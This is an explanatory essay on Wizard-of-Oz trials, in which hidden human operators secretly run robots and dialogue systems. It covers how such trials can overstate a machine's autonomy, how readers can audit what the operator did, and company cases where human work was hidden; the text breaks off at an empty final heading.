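# When trials run with a hidden human operator overstate an autonomous system

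## What a hidden-operator trial is and which claims it can support

In a Wizard-of-Oz trial, people use a system they believe is automatic while a hidden operator runs some or all of it. Researchers use such trials to test speech interfaces, tutoring programs, chatbots and social robots before a working version exists, or when the working version fails too often to be worth testing. The name comes from L. Frank Baum's 1900 novel, in which the wizard is an ordinary man working a machine from behind a screen. Every result of such a trial describes the machine and the operator together. Whether it is also evidence about the machine alone depends on what the operator did and on the specific claim.

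### One trial from both sides

In 2019 researchers asked 21 people in a food chemistry laboratory to give spoken orders to a robot vacuum cleaner. *Pulling Back the Curtain on the Wizards of Oz* (Porcheron, Fischer and Reeves, 2020) gives two transcripts of parts of the sessions, one showing what the participant saw and one that adds the hidden operator's actions.

The eleventh participant stood beside a researcher, a few metres from the robot, with three piles of debris on the floor. The researcher said that the robot was called "robovac" and that there was no right or wrong way to instruct it. The participant hesitated, then told robovac to move forward and clean. A few seconds later, a synthetic voice said it would clean forward now. The robot beeped, rolled out of its dock and started its motor.

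The operator was a second researcher who sat in the same room with a laptop and a tablet and appeared to be observing. Before the participant spoke, the operator had selected the zone in front of the dock, because earlier participants had usually picked the nearest pile. When the participant gave the order, the operator opened a half-written reply, typed "forward" into the gap, sent the sentence to a speech synthesiser and tapped the start button in the manufacturer's app. The robot then steered itself, but no software in the system recognised speech.

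The operator also decided which commands were valid. "Move" was not on the original list, but the operator accepted it when an earlier participant used it, and it counted as valid from then on. The operator sometimes hid the robot's limits. When the eighteenth participant ordered the robot to stop, the operator pressed "dock" instead of "stop", because a robot halted in the middle of the floor could not work out its position afterwards. The docking command made the robot pause for about half a minute before it set off for its base, and the pause looked like obedience. The same participant then announced a new area to clean. No prepared reply fitted, so the operator sent an apology for not understanding. Seconds later the participant said much the same thing again, and this time the operator sent the scripted question asking where to clean.

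The researchers wanted to learn how laboratory staff would phrase orders to such a robot. The sessions are good evidence of that, but they provide no evidence that a robot vacuum could follow orders spoken in a person's own words.

### Where the method came from

The earliest computer examples are older than the name. *Perspectives on Ozlab in the cloud* (Pettersson and Wik, 2014) begins its history with a self-service airline ticket machine from 1971, in which a person handled the communication with the booking system. In 1975, Malhotra studied how managers might question a computer in plain English. He had participants type requests to a "perfect" system, then read the requests himself and composed the answers from a database and his own knowledge. Few participants suspected that a person was answering, and many admired the system's range.

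In 1983 Gould, Conti and Hovanyecz tested how far people would tolerate a "listening typewriter" that knew only some words. Participants dictated into a microphone and a typist in the next room took down what they said. Any word outside a fixed vocabulary appeared on the participant's screen as a row of Xs, so the output had the limits of the planned machine even though the typist could hear everything. Kelley, who named the method that same year, used it to build a calendar program that accepted typed English. In the first round he simulated the whole program by hand. In the second, fifteen participants used a partly working version while he stepped in to keep the dialogue going. He added words and functions after each session, so he had to step in less and less.

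A hidden operator has more to do in a robot trial than in the older computer studies. Steinfeld, Jenkins and Scassellati (2009), in *The Oz of Wizard*, point out that an experimenter who drives a robot through a cluttered room is simulating its mobility, route planning and perception all at once. The surroundings affected only the participant in the computer studies, but they also affect a robot, and the operator handles the difficulties they cause it. Robins, Dautenhahn and Dubowski (2004), in *Investigating Autistic Children's Attitudes Towards Strangers with the Theatrical Robot*, described a method already in wide use in robotics, with the operator's role ranging from full remote control to making only the higher-level decisions.

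### Four kinds of human help

Under full remote control, a person supplies the robot's perception, decisions and movements. In *I Am the Robot*, Thunberg, Alissandrakis and colleagues (2026) put operators in virtual-reality headsets and had the humanoid robot Pepper copy their steps, head turns and arm movements, so Pepper stands still without an operator.

More often the operator performs one function and the machine does the rest. The vacuum cleaner navigated by itself while a person listened and chose what it said. In a speech system, the operator may replace the speech recogniser, the component that works out a reply, or the voice.

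In live supervision, by contrast, a complete system runs while a person watches, ready to correct it or take over. This is a human-assisted trial, and the person may be hidden or known to the participants. Kelley's second round worked this way, as did a training game that Pettersson and Wik describe, in which an instructor could override the characters' reactions when the speech recogniser had misheard a trainee. The amount of help varies from moment to moment, and without a log, nobody can work it out from the results.

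In selection afterwards, nobody intervenes while the machine runs, but a person later picks which recordings to show, which replies to quote or which sessions to count. This can mislead readers of the results, though not the participants. Suppose a robot completes a task in half of its attempts. If its makers film five attempts and publish the best, the chance that they have at least one success to publish is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%.

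### Levels of autonomy

Studies usually report the division of labour as a level of autonomy, meaning how much of the sensing, deciding and acting the machine does by itself. A common scheme from Parasuraman and colleagues has four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system can be highly automatic at one stage and fully manual at another. The systematic review *Human–Robot Interaction in Agriculture* uses a ten-point scale for the last two stages. At level 1 a person does everything. At level 4 the machine suggests an option that the person may accept or reject, at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto its decision, and at level 10 it decides and acts alone.

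Papers often describe a robot as "autonomous" without defining the term. Kim, Anthis and Sebo (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction*, examined 500 papers that used the term in their titles, abstracts or keywords. Of these, 238 used it only as a label. Another 235 stated or implied a definition, and 178 of those meant that no human operator was involved while the robot ran. Kim and colleagues distinguish this "operational" autonomy from five other forms, including how far a robot pursues a goal and how far its behaviour was left open beforehand. The distinction matters because a robot that plays back a fixed script needs no operator but makes no decisions. They also reject the idea that more machine involvement must mean less human involvement. A drone swarm may do a great deal by itself and still keep its operator busy. Where control is shared, the human and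 the robot may act at the same time or take turns.

A function-by-function account is more useful for judging a trial than a single autonomy level. In *Autonomy in socially assistive robotics*, Maure and Bruno (2025) coded 70 studies from 2019 to mid-2023 by who handled each sense and each type of action. A person handled the robot's vision in 24.3% of the studies and its hearing in 17.1%. They classed 68.6% of the robots as fully autonomous, 17.1% as semi-autonomous and 14.3% as non-autonomous, but their search terms favoured automated systems, so these shares do not describe the whole field. If a function could run automatically but an operator could take it over, they credited it to the robot. A robot classed as fully autonomous may therefore have been operated by a person part of the time.

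### Which side of the interaction is simulated

An operator simulates the machine and leaves the human participant real. Researchers can also do the reverse, and Steinfeld and colleagues built a framework around the symmetry. They write the behaviour of the whole system, b, as a function of the robot r, the human h and the environment e:

b = f(r, h, e)

A Wizard-of-Oz trial removes the real robot from the function, leaving f(h, e), because what the "robot" does now depends on what the person in front of it does. The inverse design, called Oz of Wizard, removes the real human and leaves f(r, e). For example, a researcher might test a gripping algorithm on thousands of simulated handshakes because no one could recruit enough people for real ones. In this terminology, "Wizard" stands for the robot and "Oz" for the human, which gives six combinations.

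| Combination | Robot | Human | An example they give |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wizard of Oz | simulated | real, measured | people obeying or refusing a robot's odd requests |
| Oz of Wizard | real, measured | simulated | a vision system tested with simplified models of human bodies |
| Wizard with Oz | partly simulated or not closely measured | real, measured | comfort ratings in a mock shop of 3 by 3 metres |
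| Oz with Wizard | real, measured | present, hardly measured | a home robot that failed in about 20 of 220 attempts to move a mug |
| Wizard and Oz | real, measured | real, measured | a service robot followed in a hospital over 15 months |
| Wizard nor Oz | simulated | simulated | a computer model of a collision-warning system |

Steinfeld and colleagues prefer Wizard and Oz because only it measures a real robot and real people together in the place where they will meet. They write that a Wizard-of-Oz trial does not measure actual robot behaviour, and that simplifying f(r, h, e) to f(h, e) assumes that the environment affects robot and human independently. This assumption is doubtful in a noisy room, where the robot mishears, the person leans in and speaks louder, and the louder speech changes what the robot hears next.

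### The overstatement

The gap between the assisted and the unassisted system has a simple definition. Let Y be an outcome on which higher is better, such as a test score or the share of requests fulfilled, and let E stand for the average over participants. Then

overstatement = E[Y with operator] − E[Y without operator]

where everything else about the system stays the same. An invented example shows how it enters a result. A school tries a tutoring robot whose operator quietly rewrites its bad explanations. Pupils with the robot average 62 points on a test, and pupils in a comparison group with no robot average 50. The published effect is 12 points. Had the robot taught alone, its pupils would have averaged 54. The overstatement is 62 − 54 = 8 points, so two thirds of the effect came from the operator. Randomly assigning pupils to the two groups does nothing to remove it, since the comparison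 group had neither the robot nor the operator.

The overstatement can also be negative. Suppose that in the same trial 50% of the robot's replies arrived within two seconds while the operator was checking them, and 95% would have done so without the checks. The trial then understates the robot's promptness by 45 percentage points. Slow operators are a known problem. Schlögl, Doherty and Luz (2024), in *Wizard of Oz Experimentation for Language Technology Applications*, a paper whose literature search dates from 2013, interviewed 20 people who had run such studies. Nine of them mentioned delays caused by the operator, more than mentioned any other difficulty. Because one trial can overstate a machine's performance on one measure and understate it on another, overstatement is defined only for a specific measure.

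Most trials measure only the average result with the operator, not the average without. Under full remote control, the second average is trivial because the system does nothing without its operator. The relevant comparison is then between the system in the trial and its automated successor, the later version in which software does what the operator did. The difference between them reflects both the loss of the operator and the quality of the new software, and no analysis of the original trial can separate the two.

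### Five claims, from best to worst supported

Hidden-operator trials are strongest at showing how people would respond to a behaviour if a system could deliver it. In an experiment that Steinfeld and colleagues describe, a robot directed more than 60 people to move books around an office, and one of its strange requests was to put expensive textbooks in the trash. The robot was either in the room or on a large screen by live video. People were more willing to carry out the strange request when the robot was in the room. An operator ran both versions, which kept the robot's responsiveness and reliability equal. The operator's help cancels out in such a comparison, provided that it was the same in both groups.

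Robins and colleagues used no machine at all. A mime artist performed one fixed sequence of movements for four autistic children aged five to ten, once in a plain grey robot costume with a mask and once in ordinary clothes. The children looked at the "robot" more, touched it more and stayed closer to it, and a repetition two months later gave similar results. The sample was small, but the design supports attributing the difference to the costume, because the mime ignored whatever the children did and so gave the "robot" no understanding that a simple machine would lack.

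A hidden-operator trial can estimate the ceiling that a perfect component would allow. *Empirical Methods for Evaluating Dialog Systems* (Paek, 2001) proposed treating human performance as the "gold standard" for a spoken dialogue system, under strict conditions. The designer picks a measure, such as the share of tasks completed, and varies only the component under study. All other input and output stays constant, so the only difference is whether the operator or the system does the processing. The designer then repeats the trial with other operators. If the question is how well a system recovers from misheard words, the operator must receive the participant's speech through the same recogniser as the system, errors included. An operator who hears the participant directly sets the ceiling for a system without those recognition errors.

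Paek illustrates the use of this standard with made-up curves that plot task completion against word error rate, which is the number of word errors divided by the number of words spoken. In the illustration even the operator completes only about 65% of tasks at an error rate of 80%. A system that scores badly there may be close to the best possible, and the distance between its curve and the operator's is more informative than its raw score. The operator's own shortfall measures the difficulty of the task. If U is the highest possible score, g(x) the operator's score at error rate x, and n the highest error rate, Paek defines the complexity of the task as

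U · n − Σ g(x), summed from x = 0 to n

which is roughly the area between a perfect record and the operator's. The whole scheme rests on the operator being an upper bound. Paek allows that for some tasks a touch-tone menu or a graphical interface might do better than a person, and in that case it should be the standard. The same holds for any task at which software has overtaken people.

A trial supports claims about *what the present machine can do* only for the functions that the machine performed itself. The vacuum study is some evidence that the robot could drive to a chosen zone, but it is no evidence about the robot's hearing. Practitioners seem to know this. Of the 20 people whom Schlögl and colleagues interviewed, 13 had used operators to explore design ideas and eight to collect data, while only two mentioned evaluating their technology. Later readers are more likely to credit the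 machine with the operator's work when they see a success rate beside the word "robot" in an abstract.

A claim about *what a product will achieve* requires everything the previous claim does, plus a forecast that engineers will build the missing part, that it will work well enough, and that customers will use the product as the trial participants did.

A trial in which an operator stops bad actions is weak evidence that the machine is safe without one. Averages hide the problem because serious failures are rare. For example, a hypothetical chatbot might produce a dangerous reply in one conversation out of 200, with an operator who catches nine in ten of them. In a trial of 200 conversations, the chance that no dangerous reply reaches a participant is about 90% with the operator and about 37% without. The assisted trial will therefore probably have a clean record, even though the chatbot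 produces dangerous replies ten times as often as they reach participants. Maure and Bruno note that researchers may prefer less autonomous robots for critical tasks where people could come to harm. That is prudent, but the resulting selection effect means that evidence about the unaided machine tends to be thinnest where a failure would do the most harm.

### "People talking to people through a robot"

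Some researchers think the problem goes deeper than a ranking of claims suggests. Maure and Bruno report the objection that a Wizard-of-Oz trial contains no real human-robot interaction, only two humans interacting through a robot. A person interprets the participant's ambiguous remarks and notices when the participant looks confused. On this view, the participant's trust, patience and pleasure are responses to human understanding, even when it is conveyed in a synthetic voice.

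The usual answer is that people behave according to what they believe they are dealing with, and there is decent evidence for this. Pettersson and Wik describe a 1993 study in which Maulsby, Greenberg and Mander simulated a software assistant called Turvy without hiding the person who played it. Users still spoke more curtly to Turvy than to the researcher beside them, and talked about Turvy and its operator as two separate beings. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were less likely to swerve out of the way of an autonomous robot than of a remote-controlled one. It is also easy to make people believe a robot is autonomous. In the trial by Thunberg and colleagues, ten of the 11 people who gave instructions to the remote-controlled Pepper judged it to be autonomous.

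This answer justifies part of the method. If belief shapes behaviour, a participant who thinks she is addressing a machine will show how people address machines, through her vocabulary, her politeness and the distance she keeps. The answer does not justify claims about the machine's responses, because a person produced them. The objection applies most strongly to ratings of understanding, intelligence and empathy. If a participant reports that the robot understood her, the understanding was the operator's. Convincing participants that a robot is autonomous also does not show that the system worked well. Pepper's operators rated their video quality at 1.8 on a five-point scale and noticed a marked delay, yet nearly all the users thought the robot was running itself.

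### The appeal to future machines

Defenders of a broader reading also argue that software will soon do what the operator did, and that the trial shows what will happen when it does. This argument has four premises.

1. Software will come to perform the operator's function as well as the operator did.
2. Software of equal average skill will give users the same experience.
3. People will behave towards it as they behaved in the trial.
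4. It will work in surroundings like those of the trial.

If all four hold, the result carries over to the future machine, though still not to the present one.

Software sometimes does come to match the operator. Porcheron and colleagues observe that automated telephone systems, which were once simulated, are now commonplace. But a trial that assumes software will match the operator is making a forecast, and Steinfeld and colleagues warn that the system it anticipates may need years of further advances. They consider it at least as risky to assume that anyone can predict technology accurately as to test robots on crude models of people. The forecast is also difficult because operators usually do more than their role's name suggests. A person employed as a "speech recogniser" also hears tone, sees the participant's face and knows what the task is. Pettersson and Wik ask how much extra information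 the operator gets that a final system could not capture. Few studies limit this information. Riek reviewed 54 robot experiments from 2001 to 2011 and found that only 11% constrained what the operator could recognise. The assumption is far more plausible when the operator is restricted to the inputs or the actions that the machine will have. Maulsby and colleagues likewise concluded from Turvy that the simulation has to stay close to what systems could realistically do and that its behaviour should follow a formal model.

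A hidden operator and an autonomous system with the same average error rate can still give users different experiences, because their errors can differ in kind. For example, an operator and a speech recogniser might each mishear one sentence in twenty. The operator mishears at random and corrects himself at the next turn, but the recogniser mostly mishears speakers with one accent, who meet the same failure so often that the system is useless to some of them. Designers can try to have operators imitate a machine's errors, but Bernsen, Dybkjær and Dybkjær, in a 1998 handbook that Pettersson and Wik quote, judged it difficult or impossible for a person to simulate the limits of a future speech recogniser precisely.

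Whether people behave the same way with a simulation as with a real system was already in dispute around 1980. Tennant objected to simulations like Malhotra's because people readily adjust their habits, so a simulation yields data that no actual system would. Dahlbäck, Jönsson and Ahrenberg argued in 1993 that, because people adapt to the limits of an existing system, studying that system cannot reveal what its users would ideally need. Both arguments are right, but about different claims. Researchers deciding what to build should watch people who have not yet learned to make allowances for a bad machine. Predicting how a given machine will perform requires watching people who are making those allowances, and an operator who understands everything gives them no reason to do so.

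The premise about surroundings fails most often for robots. The mock shop in the table above had no other customers, clutter or background noise. A hidden operator masks how much harder a real shop would be for an autonomous robot, because a person can easily steer round a pushchair. For robots, the defence therefore needs a trial in the real place, with the robot sensing and interpreting its surroundings itself.

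The appeal to future machines is still legitimate despite these replies, but it is a prediction that somebody has to test once the software exists. Kelley did this for his calendar program. After helping along the sessions of fifteen participants, he tested the resulting program with six more, and those six sessions supplied the evidence about its performance.

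## Finding out what the human did

Kelley could say what his calendar program achieved alone because he knew which of its functions he had been performing himself. Readers of other people's trials have to work out what the human operator did from the methods section, one function at a time.

### The audit

Eight functions cover most social robots, tutors and chatbots: seeing, hearing, understanding, choosing the reply, timing, speaking, moving and stopping harm. Hearing and understanding are separate because software may turn speech into text correctly while a person works out what the speaker wanted. Timing is separate because an operator who only plays prepared sentences still decides when the participant has finished talking. Maure and Bruno note that automatic systems often stop listening too early. Stopping harm includes pressing an emergency stop and holding back a dangerous reply.

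For each function, the reader records who performed it, with what information, under what rules and how often. The information matters because an operator who watches the participant's face has an advantage over a machine that receives only a transcript. The rules may range from a menu of five replies to complete freedom. The operator may have answered every question or stepped in only twice in a month.

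Papers scatter the details of what the human did, so one reading is rarely enough. Maure and Bruno used two passes when they coded their 70 studies. They first skimmed each paper for any mention of a sense or a type of action, such as "microphone" or "speech recognition", and read the surrounding passages to see whether the human or the system handled it. If that didn't settle it, they read the whole paper closely. If it was still unclear, they excluded the paper, even when it was clear about everything else.

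If a paper doesn't say whether a person or software performed a function, a reader who has to judge that particular trial cannot exclude it, and should enter "not stated". If the paper's conclusion depends on that function, it is safer to assume that a person performed it, because researchers who have automated something difficult usually name the software as part of their achievement.

When a robot and a person share a function, Maure and Bruno credit it to the robot if the robot could run it alone. That rule is workable for counting studies, but in an audit of one trial, the entry for a shared function should name both the robot and the person and give the number of times the person acted.

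### One methods section, worked through

Fischer-Janzen, Wendt and colleagues (2026), in *Eye-Tracking-Driven Shared Control for Robotic Arms*, tested a design for an eye-controlled robot arm for people with severe motor disabilities. When the user looked at a cup, for example, the planned system would work out what to do with it, locate it, choose a grasp, calculate a path and carry out the action by itself.

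In the hands-on study, 24 people without motor impairments sat in front of the arm wearing eye-tracking glasses. An experimenter sat at a computer two metres behind them, watching live video that showed where the participant was looking. When a participant's gaze settled on an object, the experimenter started the program for that object from the robot's web interface.

| Function | Who performed it | With what information | Under what rules | How often |
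|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing | glasses tracked the gaze; operator recognised the objects | live video with gaze point | watch for a gaze that settles on an object | throughout |
| Hearing | not used | | | |
| Understanding | operator | gaze video, and the order of tasks, known in advance | treat a settled gaze as a request | every task |
| Choosing the action | operator | the same | pick one of the prepared programs | every task |
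| Timing | operator | the same | start the program within a second of the selection | every task; the arm reacted after one to five seconds |
| Speaking | not used; the arm's return to its home position showed that it was ready | | | |
| Moving | robot | object positions fixed beforehand | follow a hard-coded path | every task |
| Stopping harm | layout of the room | | keep the participant's workspace apart from the robot's | throughout |

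Fischer-Janzen and colleagues report more than most, and much of the table comes from a form they filled in. They entered the level of autonomy as "Teleoperation", which is accurate for the trial, but elsewhere in the paper they classify the planned system as "Shared Control with Human Initiative". A hurried reader could easily mistake the second label for a description of what the participants used.

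The most revealing entry is the operator's knowledge of the task order. Each participant did the four tasks in a different one of the 24 possible orders, and the experimenter knew that order beforehand. In each task the participant looked at one of two objects, so the operator had to tell only those two apart and spot the right moment, although nine objects were in view. An automatic system would have to consider all nine. It would also face what eye-tracking researchers call the Midas touch problem, which is that people look at many things they do not want to select. An operator who knows that the light switch comes next will not mistake a glance at the bottle for a request to pour water.

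One operator error occurred, when the experimenter chose a wrong mode and the robot stopped. The researchers discarded the session and repeated it with a new participant. This is reasonable if the purpose is to record how people look at objects, but if a finished product had stopped in the same way, the session would have counted as a failure.

The audit also shows that the recordings of how long people looked at each object, and how often the tracked gaze missed it, are real measurements of people and of the glasses. Engineers can use them to set requirements for a recogniser. The sessions provide no success rate for recognising intentions, because a person did that, or for grasping objects, because fixed positions removed most of the difficulty.

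The same caution applies to the online survey that accompanied the study, because respondents judged the system from a video of the operator-run arm, in which it never misinterpreted the user. The 34 respondents were people with severe motor disabilities, relatives and medical professionals. Seventeen said that they or the person they cared for would be able to use the system, and three said they would not.

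### Riek's questions

The form that Fischer-Janzen and colleagues filled in comes from Riek's 2012 paper on human-robot interaction (HRI), *Wizard of Oz studies in HRI*. Riek drew it up after reviewing the 54 robot experiments mentioned earlier. The operator handled speech or language in 72.2% of them and non-verbal behaviour in 48.1%.

Riek's review distinguishes production variables, which are what the operator can make the robot do, from recognition variables, which are what the operator can perceive of the participant and the surroundings. Riek found that 90.7% of the experiments constrained production but only 11% constrained recognition. Production is easier to limit because researchers can write a list of sentences, whereas limiting recognition means building the machine's sensors and making the operator work through them. But the lack of limits on recognition is the more important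 problem. A robot with 20 prepared sentences seems as limited as a simple machine, even though a person with full human understanding picks the sentence each time.

Researchers reported measuring operator error in only two of the 54 experiments (3.7%) and training the operator beforehand in 5.4%. Some may have trained their operators without mentioning it, so the training figure may be too low. In another 24.1%, researchers reported using the method iteratively, as Kelley had, with each round of trials feeding into the next version. The review stops at 2011 and covers only robots, so these percentages do not describe current practice or chatbot trials.

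Riek's guidelines put 23 questions to researchers.

| Component | What researchers should report |
|---|---|
| Robot | how many robots; what kind; which components were autonomous and which the operator controlled; what the robot could do; what the researchers hypothesised about it |
| User | how many people in total and per trial; who they were and how the researchers sampled them; what instructions they received; what behaviour the researchers expected; whether the simulation convinced them; what they expected of the robot before and after |
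| Operator | how many operators; who they were, for example the researcher, a laboratory colleague or someone uninformed; whether they knew the hypothesis; the production variables and how the researchers controlled them; the recognition variables and how the researchers controlled them; how the researchers controlled for deliberate and accidental error; how much training the operators had and of what sort |
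| General | where the experiment took place; what stayed constant in the surroundings and how; which scenarios the researchers used; whether the experiment was part of an iterative design process; whether the paper discusses the limits of the method |

The seven operator questions are the most useful ones for an audit. The number of operators matters because two people may run the same robot differently. Li showed in a series of experiments in 2012 that a change of operator, the operator's screen layout and the operator's interpretation of what participants did all affected how consistently a simulated system behaved. Whether the operator knows the hypothesis matters because an operator who expects the friendly version of a robot to do better can help it by answering a little faster. In the robot-arm study, the operator was an experimenter who knew its purpose.

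Even when a paper answers all 23 questions in the guidelines, the audit should include two things they lack. The first is a count of how often the operator acted, which matters a great deal when a person only corrects a working system but little when a person does everything. The second is a separate question about who prevented harm.

### How often a person was involved

Several reviews have counted operators in robot research. Their figures differ widely, mainly because they cover different kinds of study.

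Huijnen, Lexis and colleagues (2016), in *Mapping Robots to Therapy and Educational Objectives for Children with Autism*, searched for journal articles in which researchers had tried a robot with autistic children. In 19 of the studies, or 60%, a person controlled the robot remotely without the child noticing. Knowing which robot a study used was not enough to tell whether it ran autonomously, since of eight studies with the small humanoid Nao, four ran it autonomously, three controlled it remotely and one combined the two.

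*A Review of Personality in Human-Robot Interactions* (Robert, Alahmad and colleagues, 2020) covers 84 studies of how a person's or a robot's personality affects how they interact. A hidden operator controlled the robot in 24 of them, and the robot reacted to people by itself in only ten. In six more, the robot followed a fixed sequence whatever the participant did, and another four combined a hidden operator with automatic behaviour. In the remaining 40, the researchers either did not state how they controlled the robot or did not rely on any one method.

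*From Characterising Three Years of HRI to Methodology and Reporting Recommendations* (Baxter, Kennedy and colleagues, 2016) examined every full paper from three years of the field's main conference and split hidden operators into two kinds. A perceptual operator replaces a function for which software already exists, such as speech recognition, usually to save time. A cognitive operator decides what the robot says or does, and may lead people to credit it with abilities that do not exist. Cognitive operators were more common, appearing in 16 studies compared with nine for perceptual operators. The distinction helps a reader judge how far a result might apply to an autonomous robot, since existing software could at least attempt the perceptual operator's job.

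| Review | Studies | Person ran some or all of the robot | No operator | Control unstated or of no single type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huijnen and colleagues | 32 with autistic children, up to February 2015 | 22 | 10 | none listed |
| Baxter and colleagues | 96 from one conference, 2013–2015 | 25 with a hidden operator, 14 under open remote control | 46 | not counted separately |
| Robert and colleagues | 84 on personality, 2005–2017 | 28 | 16 | 40 |
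| Maure and Bruno | 70 on assistive robots, 2019 to mid-2023 | 22 | 48 | excluded |

The table's rows do not show a trend towards autonomy. Maure and Bruno's sample overrepresents both autonomous robots and clear reporting, because they searched for "machine learning" or "artificial intelligence" and excluded unclear papers. The last column is also a reason for caution, because its count for Robert and colleagues' review is larger than the count of hidden-operator studies.

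Searching a paper for the word "wizard" is not a reliable test for a hidden operator. Baxter and colleagues found that five of 26 papers with a hidden operator never used the word, so a search would miss about one in five. They also often found it hard to tell how autonomous a robot was. Only 40 of the 96 studies gave all the information they looked for, which included basics such as the participants' average age.

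In Maure and Bruno's breakdown by function, people controlled movement in 24.3% of the studies, speech in 17.1% and facial expressions in 7.1%, but the robot always handled touch itself, usually through a tablet. Readers should be most suspicious about hearing. A person did the robot's listening in 8.7% of laboratory studies, but in 21.6% of those in schools, homes, shops and other real settings. In studies with children of 12 or under, software did the listening in 10%, a person did it in 30%, and the remaining 60% involved no listening. If a paper from those years describes a robot chatting freely with a class of seven-year-olds and names no speech recogniser, a hidden listener is a likely explanation.

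Maure and Bruno found that 82.6% of laboratory studies used fully autonomous robots, compared with 62.2% of those in real settings, even though operators are easy to hide in a laboratory. The difference was not statistically significant, but they plausibly suggest that autonomous robots are most likely to work in quiet, orderly rooms. A trial in a real school therefore has a more realistic setting, but the robot's operation may be less realistic if noise led the researchers to bring in an operator.

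### Whether participants knew

What participants knew matters to an audit because it affects how they behave, and because researchers who told participants about the operator have little reason to leave the operator out of the paper. Users knew the level of autonomy in ten (45.5%) of Maure and Bruno's 22 studies with some human control.

That figure is inflated by studies in which the users operated the robot themselves, such as children steering it in a lesson. These make up eight of the ten. The other two were among five studies in which a professional, such as a caregiver or police officer, operated the robot, and in both the operator's face appeared on its screen. None of the ten came from the nine studies in which researchers operated the robot. Excluding the self-operated robots, participants knew that a person was operating the robot in two of 14 studies.

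Maure and Bruno also recorded whether users learned beforehand what the robot could sense and do. Researchers told them in 24.3% of all 70 studies, let them find out in a warm-up session in another 32.9%, and did neither in the remaining 42.9%. One parent in a home storytelling study said of the robot Jibo that "you do not really know if it is really understanding you". Participants who are this unsure cannot help a reader find out whether the robot or the operator did the work, however carefully researchers interview them afterwards.

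### Newer forms ask less about the operator

Baxter and colleagues recommended that every paper state clearly how autonomous the robot was and what the operator did. They also advised against using an operator-run robot as the benchmark in a comparison. *A Systematic Review on Reproducibility in Child-Robot Interaction*, a 2023 review of 325 studies from 2020 to 2022, still found gaps in the reporting of basic details such as children's ages and session lengths, and offered its own checklist.

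The most ambitious attempt at a common standard is P3108, a project of the engineering body IEEE. *Towards Improved Replicability of Human Studies in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bagchi, Holthaus and colleagues, 2023) presents the project's draft reporting form, which researchers would attach to their papers as an appendix. The form is meant to make studies easier to repeat and to combine. The paper cites a meta-analysis that found 121 relevant studies but could use only 26.

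For an audit, the draft improves on Riek's guidelines by including fields for the data, the analysis code and the scripts for instructions. It also requires researchers to report how many participants and trials they excluded after the study and why, for example because the system failed, which would expose any selection of successful sessions. But it covers the operator less well than Riek's guidelines do. One field, "Control Method", records whether the system was autonomous, operator-run or a hybrid. The fields that Bagchi and colleagues describe include no separate entries for what the operator could perceive, how well trained they were or how often they erred. A researcher could complete the form by writing "hybrid" without explaining what the operator did.

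The final version of IEEE P3108 may differ from the current draft. In May 2026, *Call for Reviewers* (Bagchi, 2026) invited comments on the draft, which was 65 to 70 pages long and included a chapter on study reporting. Bagchi planned to submit it to IEEE that year, and IEEE lists P3108 as an active project. Until journals and conferences require a standard like this, readers have to rely on whatever each research team chose to report.

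### Work that no form records

Even a completed form describes the operator's job as the researchers planned it. Porcheron and colleagues filmed their own robot-vacuum sessions with two cameras and recorded the operator's screen, and the recordings show that much more happened than such a plan would describe.

The rules changed during the study. The operator began accepting "move" as a command after one participant used it, made other decisions on the spot, and kept track of them on sticky notes, which the researchers later copied into a digital document. Porcheron and colleagues did this for consistency, and it suited their aim of collecting the words people use. In a study that measured success, it would mean that the robot understood more in the last session than in the first, and readers would not see the change if the paper printed only the final script.

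The operator also prepared responses before the participant had finished speaking. While the eighteenth participant was still asking the robot to stop, the operator had the pointer over the correct reply and a finger over the correct button. The robot stopped within about a second. An operator who knows the scenario can prepare in this way, so a fast response in such a trial is poor evidence of how quickly software would react.

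The second researcher, who stood beside the participant and supposedly only explained the tasks, also helped run the robot. When the vacuum stalled in front of its base, that researcher said aloud that it seemed to be having a problem. The operator, who could not speak without revealing the deception, typed "I have a problem", and the synthetic voice said it. After adjusting the loudspeaker on top of the robot, the researcher announced that he would give the next instruction himself. To the participant this sounded like a new attempt, but the operator also learned from it which command to expect, and the robot obeyed that command.

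So the robot seemed to the participant able to report its own faults and recover from them, although two people had arranged both by talking through it. Neither ability would appear in a list of the robot's functions. An audit therefore has to cover everyone in the room, including those whose stated job is to greet participants, explain the tasks or look after the equipment.

The recordings also show why operator error is hard to count. When the participant announced "a new area to clean", the operator apologized for not understanding. This was arguably a mistake, because the script called for the question "where should I clean?" But the participant could also have been introducing further directions, which the robot was not supposed to follow. Porcheron and colleagues could discuss the case because they had the video. Without recordings, an operator who reports no errors may have made some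 without noticing.

The most useful records to request from researchers are the operator's instructions with the dates of any changes, the log of commands, and a few unedited recordings that show both the operator and the participant. Comparing the log with a recording shows what the log leaves out, such as a choice the operator made before the participant spoke or a hint from a colleague.

### When a company hides the operator

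Researchers who use a hidden operator normally tell their readers, though not always clearly. Companies that sell a product as automatic may have reasons not to disclose the human's role. Investigators then tend to learn how much humans did from internal records, which they can demand.

Presto Automation sold a voice system that took drive-through orders, and told investors that the system eliminated human order-taking. In January 2025 the US Securities and Exchange Commission found in a settled case that the vast majority of orders had required human intervention. Bloomberg had already reported in December 2023, from the company's filings, that off-site workers in countries such as the Philippines helped with more than 70% of customer interactions. Customers could not have discovered this by listening, because the workers were correcting the system from another continent.

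The shopping app Nate was supposed to complete purchases on any online shop's website by itself. In April 2025, federal prosecutors in New York charged its founder, Albert Saniger, with fraud. According to the indictment, he told investors that the app automated more than 90% of transactions, when the true rate was effectively zero and contractors in the Philippines made the purchases by hand. If so, investors could not have discovered this by trying the app, because a successful purchase looked the same whether software or a contractor made it.

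An intervention rate is hard to interpret without its unit, such as replies or orders. Suppose a person corrects 7% of a voice system's replies, and an average order takes ten replies. If the corrections fall at random, the share of orders with at least one correction is 1 − 0.93¹⁰, or about 52%. The company could truthfully advertise that its software handles 93% of replies alone, even though a person steps into about half of the orders. The rate also depends on who counts as a "human". If it counts only interventions by restaurant staff, it leaves out those by workers in a remote call centre.

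Buyers and investors can ask for both definitions in writing, and for the number of people employed per thousand transactions to monitor or correct the system. Staffing figures are a useful check because they do not depend on how the company defines an intervention. If the number of remote workers rises in proportion to orders, people are probably still doing much of the work.

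## How the operator changes the result

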